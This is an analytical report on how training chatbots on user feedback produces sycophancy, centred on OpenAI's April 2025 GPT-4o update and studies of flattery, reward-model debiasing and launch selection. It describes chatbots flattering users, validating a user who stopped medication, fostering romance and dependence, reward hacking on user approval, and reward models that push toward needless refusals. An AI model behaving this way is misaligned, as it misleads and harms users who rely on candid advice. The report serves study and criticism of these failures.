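ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that added a reward based on these clicks to its training, along with several other changes. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. When one user wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

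OpenAI explained the failure twice. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May. Neither gives figures for the weights in the reward or for how much more often the model flattered people.

### What OpenAI changed

To build an update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. During reinforcement learning, it uses several reward signals to score each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and more recent data. One of the feedback changes was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

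OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company hasn't explained what that signal measures. Adding a new reward term can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same, because training responds to the difference in total reward between replies.

Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. The thumbs reward adds 0.5 to the candid reply and 0.8 to the flattering one. Another change, such as memory, helps the chatbot fit its flattery to the user, which earns the flattering reply another 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

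| Version | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| With the thumbs reward | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| With the memory change | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| With both | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The candid reply wins when the team tests either change alone but loses when the team combines them. OpenAI suspects that changes that had each looked beneficial combined to make the model sycophantic, and this is one way that could have happened. Testing the thumbs reward alone does show a sign of the problem, since the candid reply's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. But a team would notice that only if it was measuring flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

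OpenAI also wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### How the update passed its tests

The model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of those that test behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in a small A/B test. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, among other measures, in such tests. A model trained on thumbs ratings ought to do well on them, so this result was weak evidence that its replies had become better.

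OpenAI also has experts talk to each model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

A New York Times investigation is more critical of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The model, known internally as "HH", won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If this account is right, OpenAI had a specific warning from its own staff before the release, rather than only a vague unease.

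OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder notes that this earlier version also had problems with sycophancy.

### How much the thumbs reward explains

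The thumbs reward probably contributed to the model's flattery. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards them. The model became more flattering in an update that added the reward, and less so when OpenAI went back to the version without it.

But rolling back the update also removed all the other changes, possibly including one unrelated to training. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. The quick improvement on Sunday night is consistent with that explanation, but also with unwanted behaviour learned in training, which new instructions can suppress for a while.

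Testing the thumbs reward separately would have required a model with every other change and a weight of zero on thumbs ratings, like the version of Meta's assistant trained without hearts. If that model had flattered people just as much, the thumbs reward would be very unlikely to have been necessary for the failure. Testing all three changes that OpenAI names in this way would take five models: the full update, three versions that each leave out one change, and the old version. Measuring every interaction between the changes would take eight. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments independently, so it may have some of these results, but it hasn't published them.

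Georgetown Law's brief attributes the failure to heavier weights on user satisfaction and calls it reward hacking. That fairly describes the direction of the change, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the thumbs reward was. The brief also lists cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and to the time it spent on safety testing. Those cuts might help explain why OpenAI missed the model's flattery, but they wouldn't have caused it.

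Before OpenAI added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training, it was already training the model on which of two replies users preferred. ChatGPT was showing users such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called this training "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

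Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than OpenAI expected on LM Arena, a public site where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The approach also raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

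Leaving out thumbs ratings would therefore still have left users' choices between replies as a record of what they liked in the moment. The two probably correlate, because a person who gives flattery a thumbs-up is also likely to choose it over a blunter reply. This would be passive recovery, which may be why the restored version was still somewhat sycophantic. But OpenAI hasn't published the correlation or said how much of the primary reward came from users' choices.

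### Whether to train on thumbs at all

In its first account of the update, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is sensible, because a user who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant may be unhappy with that answer after losing their savings on the plan.

Long-term satisfaction is hard to turn into a reward, however, because a user may exchange hundreds of messages with ChatGPT before giving an opinion, and the developer has to work out which messages shaped it. Satisfaction with a flattering chatbot can also last. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and so many users objected to the colder tone that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One of them told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he should take people's strong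 bonds with the old model as a measure of success. If surveyed, these users would have rated GPT-4o very highly for long-term satisfaction.

Two critics would go further than reweighting the training signals. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to use yes-or-no feedback only to assess its models, never as a reward, and to be very careful with other kinds of user feedback.

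OpenAI argues that the signal is worth keeping because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is reasonable, and it suggests a compromise of training only on thumbs-downs. That could still teach a chatbot to agree with users' mistakes, because users who dislike being corrected can give a thumbs-down too. This would happen if, for example, 6 per cent of users gave a thumbs-down to a correction and only 2 per cent gave one to a reply that agreed with their mistake.

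Under Mowshowitz's proposal, the clicks would keep much of their value as fault reports. A rise in thumbs-downs on tax questions could lead staff to check the tax answers and correct the training data where the answers were wrong. This would be slower than training on the clicks, since people would have to investigate what a reward model could learn from millions of them. Using feedback to assess models also carries a risk, because OpenAI launched the April update after users reacted well to it in a test. The proposal makes most sense if good scores from users can't outweigh bad ones from experts.

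In May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. None of these measures excludes a signal from training. When Georgetown Law's brief appeared that July, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes.

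### What OpenAI says it optimises for

When the update went out, OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under that rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should act as a firm sounding board when a user asks for criticism. The rule had too little effect on a model whose training rewards favored sycophancy and whose launch tests didn't check for it.

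In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback but did not describe the change.

OpenAI still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Favouring return visits over time spent is a real change of target, since the two did not move together in Chai's trial. But counting return visits doesn't distinguish a useful assistant from one that a lonely person has come to depend on. It would also have given little protection in April if HH won its tests because people came back more often. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates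 had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In October 2025 he set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

In its August statement, OpenAI describes how it judges the product, which is the top level of the hierarchy that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but does not say which signals go into the reward.

In the system card for GPT-5, a safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says it scored replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues analysed, and it also depends on how well the scoring detects subtle flattery.

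### "Better use of user signals"

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, he called in his memo for "better use of user signals" and gave as an example that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena.

This fits poorly with the promise from seven months earlier. People on LM Arena choose between two answers soon after reading them, the kind of short-term judgement OpenAI had blamed for the April failure. A model could rise in the ranking by being more accurate or more agreeable, and the ranking alone wouldn't show which.

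The quoted parts of the memo don't fully support Tangermann's reading in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which was that OpenAI would rely on user feedback in place of checks by professionals, even if its models became more sycophantic. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful.

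OpenAI's position after the failure was thus to limit the weight of user feedback, not to exclude it. The theory of optimal weights supports this as long as the weight is small enough. Because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy, it was better able than in April to notice if the weight was too large. But using more feedback visibly increased daily users, so OpenAI was likely to face pressure to raise the weight.

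### Scrutiny in 2026

OpenAI had rules on dependence as well as flattery by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It should also not present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships to users it believes are under 18. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of emotional reliance among teenagers. These tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't show how often problems arise in ordinary use. The card's short section on training describes using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but doesn't list the rewards.

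In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence.

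Sycophancy by itself is weak evidence that a developer wanted more engagement, because work by Shapira and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can become flattering without that aim. Records of what OpenAI knew would be much stronger evidence, particularly the A/B results for HH and the testers' warnings. If the company ever trained a version of the April update without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the results would also show how much of the flattery came from that signal.

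## Studies of flattery: how it enters ratings and whether removing its cues works

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from users' preference for being flattered. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to receive an approving or a critical reply and then asking them all the same questions.

### How people rate approval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They write that earlier research, including *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* by M. Sharma and others, measured agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Someone who wants advice about a quarrel makes few claims that anyone could look up, so Cheng and colleagues measured whether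 a chatbot approved of what the user had done.

Researchers tested 11 chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had blamed the poster every time, but the chatbots took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average. These tests date from March to August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

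In two of the experiments, people imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how much people's answers differed after approval compared with after criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

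| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feels in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People in a dispute rated approving replies higher than critical ones, but the approving replies made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

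The critical chatbot was harsh, though. The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the instructions for the live chat. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A good friend would usually say something in between, but the researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in quality ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned, especially in the live chat, where the conflicts were ambiguous and nobody had established that the participant was wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence here, since the forum had already blamed the person whose place the participants took.

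One of the experiments also varied the tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who removed the warm phrases but kept the approval would probably leave most of the harm in place.

Asking users whether a reply was fair wouldn't help much either. Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "honest" about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that varied the stated author, people rated a reply lower if they thought it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

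### From a rating to a reward

Training can enlarge even a gap as small as 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error in the live-chat experiment implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned from comparisons like these would give approving replies a reward about 0.37 points higher than critical ones.

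The exact formula that Shapira and colleagues derived shows what training would do with that lead. Suppose a chatbot approves of the user in 30 per cent of its replies before training:

| Strength of training (β) | Share of replies that approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 5 | 73% |

The calculation is rough because the ratings came from different people discussing different conflicts. Annotators who saw both replies side by side might choose the approving one more or less than 59 per cent of the time.

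Training on return visits instead of ratings might not avoid the problem. People in the live chat said they were 13 per cent more inclined to use the approving chatbot again for similar questions, though nobody checked whether they did.

### Romance in long conversations

Real chat logs show what flattery looks like over months of use, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the messages for 28 features, such as claims that the chatbot was conscious.

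More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages had at least one feature that the researchers class as sycophantic. This broad category includes summaries of what the user has just said, which made up 36 per cent of messages and which any good listener might offer. It is harder to excuse the 37.5 per cent of messages in which the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand importance.

When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and the way they calculated it weakens the evidence that romance keeps people talking. They compared messages that came the same fraction of the way through their conversations. A romantic message halfway through a conversation of 200 messages has 100 messages after it, and an ordinary one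 halfway through a conversation of 80 has 40, even if the romance did nothing to prolong the conversation. The result may mean only that romantic messages occur in long conversations, perhaps because attached users both stay longer and say affectionate things.

It is also unclear whether the user or the chatbot starts it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. This suggests that chatbots often follow the user's lead, though it doesn't rule out that they encouraged the user earlier.

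The 19 people are far from typical users. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, some had appeared in news stories, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The labels are also imperfect. On a test sample, they matched the majority view of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

However, even a correlation matters if a developer rewards long conversations. A reward model learns associations whether or not they are causal, as Meta's did when it learned to associate "bye" with hearts. If romantic messages occur mostly in long conversations, a model that predicts whether users will continue will tend to score romantic replies highly, and training will produce more of them. This would happen on an ordinary service only if the association held among ordinary users, which these logs can't show.

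### Three attempts at removal

If ratings favour flattery, a developer can try to remove whatever cues give it an advantage. Meta's teams have tried this with three simpler features:

| Feature | What the team did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Deleted them from replies before the reward model scored them | Emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps |
| Refusals | Filtered out training data that punished proper refusals | The reward model's bias against refusals shrank only marginally |
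| Length | Kept the correlation between reward and length small | Replies became 2% shorter at the higher weight on hearts and 1% longer at the lower one |

The emoji experiment comes from Meta's character chatbots. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise in emojis to imitation. A language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, and the earlier turns in the training conversations still contained emojis because only the reward model's data had been cleaned.

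Imitation is probably part of the answer. It explains why the chatbot used emojis, but it is a weaker explanation for why emoji use rose during training, because the earlier turns were fixed text and the number of emojis in them didn't grow. The reward may still have favoured emojis indirectly, for example by favouring cheerful wording that often comes with them. The team reports no parallel run with emojis left in the reward model's input, so deleting them may also have prevented a larger rise.

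The team now cleans the conversations as well. Its chatbots had been overusing phrases such as "mind blown" and "OMG", and "OMG" alone appeared in about 4 per cent of replies. An automatic filter removed many of these phrases from the example replies and the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and the phrases became 60 per cent less common in live use. This is encouraging, but the team changed both sets of data at the same time and can't say which change mattered more.

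The refusal and length results come from Meta's trial of hearts. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the heart predictor learned to give refusals lower scores. This bias is closely related to flattery, since in both cases users reject an answer they ought to get. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to filter out the misleading examples. When this barely helped, they left the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias. This didn't fully work, since both versions trained on hearts scored somewhat worse on safety than the version trained without them.

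### Why correcting refusals worked better than filtering

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had the same problem and got a much larger effect. Their reward model learns from what users write after a reply, and users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request. Another language model looked for complaints of this kind and corrected about 572 of them, in a data set of 186,000 examples. For the smaller of their two reward models, the results on a standard test were:

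| | Without the corrections | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a proper refusal when the request is sensitive | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

Changing 0.3 per cent of the data was enough to reverse how the reward model scored refusals. But it also raised the share of harmless cases in which the model wrongly marked down a helpful answer from 3 per cent to 28 per cent. A chatbot trained on that reward might refuse far too often.

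One likely reason this result differs from Meta's is that filtering only removes examples. If hardly anyone puts a heart on a refusal, deleting the worst cases still leaves the heart predictor with almost no examples of refusals that deserved approval, which corrected examples supply. Meta's small classifier may also have missed many of the misleading cases.

Nie and colleagues' work on Hindi fits this explanation. Their reward model preferred English replies even when users wrote in Hindi. To correct this, the team collected extra comparisons and also trained the chatbot directly on examples of its mistakes. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent. Here too the team added examples of the right behaviour, and it had the advantage that anyone can tell whether a reply is in Hindi.

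### Why length stayed under control

Length is even easier to measure than whether a refusal is proper, because a program can count words, while judging a refusal takes some understanding of the request. This is one reason length is a poor guide to whether removing the cues of flattery would work.

Hiding emojis from the reward model stops it from rewarding them directly, but it can still favour an exclamation mark or a gushing phrase that usually comes with one. A low correlation between reward and length is a stronger condition. If long replies scored better because they contained more reassurance, for example, reward would correlate with length even though nobody was rewarding length itself. The emoji experiment therefore resembles giving a feature zero weight while leaving its proxies in place, whereas the length check resembles a score that is neutral overall.

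Han and colleagues don't explain how they kept the correlation small. They may have altered the heart predictor or only checked that it had no strong preference. They also didn't train a chatbot on a heart predictor that favoured long replies, so the trial can't show how much replies would have grown without the precaution. Still, the tone of the replies clearly changed while their length stayed about the same, which was the result the precaution was meant to produce.

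Nie and colleagues use a related check on a list of features. They compare how often each appears in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected, and discard pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis. Then they measure the same features in the chatbot's own replies after each stage of training. This last step exposed the emoji problem, which a check of the reward model alone would have missed.

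### Reward models that ignore a cue

Other researchers have tried to train the reward model itself to ignore misleading cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to identify the qualities that should decide between two answers to a question, such as accuracy. It then trains the reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the answers differ in one of those qualities, and the reward model is trained to score the better answer higher. In the second, the answers differ only in features that don't matter and are labelled a tie, so the reward model learns to give equal scores to a plain and an ornate version of the same answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4 per cent, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to list the misleading cues in advance.

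*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains a network to separate the information in a text into a part that carries the bias and a part that doesn't, so that the reward model receives only the second part. Like Meta's deletion of emojis, this withholds a cue from the reward model, but it can in principle remove cues that have no fixed set of symbols. The researchers tried it on sycophancy.

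*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes a similar separation and tests it on the length of answers to mathematical problems. Average reward hardly varied between the shortest group of answers and the longest, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The study also measured how often chatbots trained on this reward gave better replies than the model they had started from. This win rate shows whether replies improved overall, but it could rise whether flattery became rarer or more common.

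*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests the problem more directly by giving reward models replies that are "flattering but wrong" and measuring how much accuracy the models lose. The paper's new method stayed accurate more consistently than an ordinary reward model and an earlier robust design, even when a large part of the training data contained misleading signals.

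These results are promising for questions with a known answer, but they are harder to extend to flattery in general. Agreement is a different kind of cue from length, because users are often right and a chatbot should then agree with them. Suppose that users who suggest an answer are right 80 per cent of the time, and that a reward model can't check the facts. It would pick the correct reply 80 per cent of the time if it always favoured agreement, but would do no better than chance if it ignored agreement. Removing the cue helps only if the reward model can judge the answer in some other way, so improving its knowledge may reduce flattery as much as removing its biases.

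Requests for personal advice may have no correct answer to check a reply against. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user by contradicting them, so a reward model that had learned to penalize agreement might count it as honest disagreement.

Removing a cue from the reward model also does not guarantee that the chatbot will be free of it, as the emoji result showed. To find out whether one of these methods reduces flattery, a team would have to train two chatbots that differ only in the reward model, give both the same disputes, and count how often each approves of someone who behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues have published a data set and a measure that would suit this test.

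### Learning from users' complaints

Some developers instead make users' reactions the main source of reward. Their case is reasonable, and their results are better than one would expect given the problems with thumbs-up ratings.

The reward model by Peng and colleagues draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17 per cent were negative and only 1 per cent were positive. A language model sorted the messages into five levels. The researchers dropped the neutral level and numbered the others from 1 (the user rejects the reply) to 4 (the user is explicitly satisfied). The reward for a new reply is its expected level:

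reward = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

The researchers then used this reward to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model wrote eight replies and learned to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and writing rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with a reward model built from conventional preference data.

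The reward model was also unusually good at choosing a correct answer over a wrong but more attractively written one. On the hard version of a test for this, the larger model scored 69.7 per cent, while the conventional reward models scored between 42.1 and 62.8. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. This seems plausible, since a person who types out what went wrong has usually tried to use the answer, and it is a point in favour of training on complaints rather than hearts.

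None of their main tests measures flattery, though, and the labelling could let it in. When a user wrongly insists that the chatbot has made a mistake, a correct reply gets a label of 2. The researchers checked whether complaints were justified when the chatbot had refused a request, but not when it had stated an unwelcome fact. Given how much 572 corrected refusals changed the reward model, a similar check on disputed facts could be worthwhile.

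The other way is through level 3, which covers users who stay engaged, such as by asking a relevant follow-up question. The researchers also moved about 12,000 neutral messages into the positive group because they came close to a positive message on the same topic. Both choices make sense when a user is working through a programming problem, but in conversations like those Moore and colleagues studied, they would credit a chatbot for keeping a deluded user interested.

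### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a chatbot directly for the emotions of simulated users. A language model plays a person with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each chatbot reply, the model works out how the person would feel and updates a mood score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The chatbot's instructions are to cheer up a friend or to bring the two of them closer.

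The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by the best commercial model they listed. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Its score on a standard maths test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6 per cent.

This is an improvement, because the original model was bad at comforting people. Someone who is grieving or frightened may need comfort more than analysis, and warmth isn't flattery when there is nothing to correct.

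But praise for the user's qualities, thoughts and actions became much more frequent during training, which Wang and colleagues count as a success. "Deep empathy", a category that includes agreeing with the user's view by telling a similar story about oneself, also became much more frequent. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. To look for reward hacking, the researchers checked whether the chatbot had raised its score simply by writing more. They found that it hadn't and concluded that it had learned genuine empathy, although empty praise would easily pass the same check.

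The simulated user's hidden intention gives some protection against flattery, because praise that misses the point can worsen the user's mood. Early in training, praise worsened mood on average, and it began to help only later. The chatbot seems to have learned when praise would please the user, a skill that is useful for both comforting and flattering people.

The same language model normally played the user in training and in the test, so the test couldn't show whether the chatbot had learned that model's peculiarities. A separate language-model judge also found improvement in five skills, which included insight and the ability to propose solutions but not honesty.

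Making the simulated users harder to please didn't give better results. The stricter users accepted the chatbot's approach 33 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary ones. The chatbot trained on the stricter users scored 66.4 on the original test, and even on a test with strict users it scored lower than the one trained on ordinary users (44.7 against 59.6). Wang and colleagues think the stricter users were too reserved to give the model enough feedback to learn from. A developer who wants less flattery would probably do better to penalise it separately than to make the simulated users stricter.

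The released models make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could give the original Qwen model and its trained version the Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and compare how often each model sides with the poster. If the trained version consoled people more often but told them just as often that they were in the wrong, that would be good evidence that a chatbot can learn from users' moods without learning to flatter them.

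## Signals withheld from training so that they can serve as a check

Developers sometimes leave a good signal out of training so that they can later use it to test whether the rest of the training helped. For example, the Reddit forum's verdicts would be a fair test of a chatbot that learned from simulated moods, because nobody trained it to match them. If its developers had rewarded it for agreeing with the forum about those posts, a good result would be weak evidence of how it treats other people who are in the wrong.

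### What training does to a measure

A chatbot's survey score might be the sum of how useful it is and how pleasant it sounds. If these two qualities vary equally and independently among chatbots that a team trained without using the survey, and one of these chatbots scores 10 points higher than another, the best guess is that 5 of those points come from usefulness.

Now the team trains a chatbot to raise the score, and pleasantness is four times as easy to raise as usefulness. A gain of 10 points might then consist of 8 points of pleasantness and 2 of usefulness. Anyone who still assumes that half the gain is usefulness will overestimate the improvement in usefulness by a factor of 2.5.

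Hearts similarly became a worse sign of helpfulness in Meta's trial, where the version that earned the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score. Likewise, version 12 of Meta's character chatbots scored very well on its own reward model, but people used it slightly less.

A chatbot that has learned to flatter will flatter new users too, so testing on them won't reveal the problem, though it does reveal when a model has memorised particular examples. Fresh survey answers are more useful when a system has trained on predicted answers, because they can show that it exploited the predictor's mistakes. But they can't reveal a fault in the survey question, because if people enjoy flattery, their real answers will be as favourable as the predicted ones.

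### Hearts and surveys as tests

Meta's heart predictor worked well as a test of models that the team hadn't trained on hearts. Han and colleagues ran ten such models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live results. Even allowing for the small number of models, the true correlation is probably between about 0.80 and 0.99.

For the two models that the team did train on hearts, the paper reports only that predicted and actual hearts rose together. It doesn't show whether the predictor correctly estimated the size of the increase, which is the estimate that training on a predictor is most likely to make inaccurate.

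Han and colleagues found similarly high correlations for several other reactions. They warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict, as are signals that depend little on particular replies.

Social platforms use some surveys in a similar way. Two platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe asked users how satisfied they were with the whole product, and used the answers to evaluate launches or, with a holdout group, long-term progress. Meta also ran a continuing survey called TRIPS, which asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced things such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Such answers can reveal harassment that a classifier misses, because whether a message is harmful may depend on who sent it. In 2020 Instagram found, by comparison with a holdout group, that recent product changes had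 made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common.

Platforms probably lose little by keeping these answers out of ranking, because an answer about a whole week doesn't refer to any particular post and would be hard to turn into a score for one. The drawback is that such measures are noisy, often too noisy to guide everyday decisions, according to an internal Facebook document.

### Choosing the best of ten

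Launch tests can bring back a signal that training left out, and the size of the effect is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a team trains ten models without using signal A, then launches the one that scores highest on a metric that correlates 0.5 with A across the ten. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected rise in A is

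1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 standard deviations

The standard deviation here is the spread among the candidate models, so the rise is small in practice if they barely differ on A. Other ways of choosing give different results:

| How the team chooses | Expected rise in A |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 on the metric | 0.28 SD |
| Best of 10 on the metric | 0.77 SD |
| Best of 100 on the metric | 1.25 SD |
| Best of 10 on the average of this metric and three that are unrelated to it and to A | 0.38 SD |
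| Best of 10 on the average of four metrics that each correlate 0.5 with A and have nothing else in common | 1.16 SD |
| Best of 10 on the metric, after testers reject the two models highest on A | About 0.1 SD |
| Any model outside the worst tenth on the metric | 0.10 SD |

Having fewer candidates helps, but adding metrics helps only if the new ones don't also correlate with A. Users may give a flattering chatbot higher ratings, return to it more often and choose its replies over others, so a team that averaged these three metrics could increase flattery more than one that used ratings alone.

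Rejecting models that fall below a minimum score has much less effect than picking the model with the highest score. A company that wants to avoid angering users could reject the few models with very poor ratings and ignore ratings when choosing among the rest. If it instead launched whichever of ten models scored highest on a predictor as accurate as Meta's, hearts would rise by 1.46 standard deviations, nearly as much as if it had picked the model with the most hearts.

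Testers can do more than a minimum score can if they recognise the unwanted behaviour and the company listens to them. OpenAI didn't listen to its testers when it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Testers also need a veto over every release, because the effect can build up. If each new set of ten starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, A will have risen by nearly 4 standard deviations after five releases.

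Selection also makes the winner look better than it is. If half the variance in the ten scores is luck, the winner's lead should shrink by about half in a second test. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix for a similar bias in OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. The researchers had been using the same samples of the model's behaviour, 30 under each of two conditions, both to pick suitable problems and to measure the results. They now use 60 per cent of the samples to pick the problems and the rest to measure. With this change, an apparent decline late in one training run turned out to come from noise.

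A company could likewise use one group of users to choose a model and another to measure its quality. This would correct the estimate of quality, but the model it launched would still have more of A.

### Written reasoning

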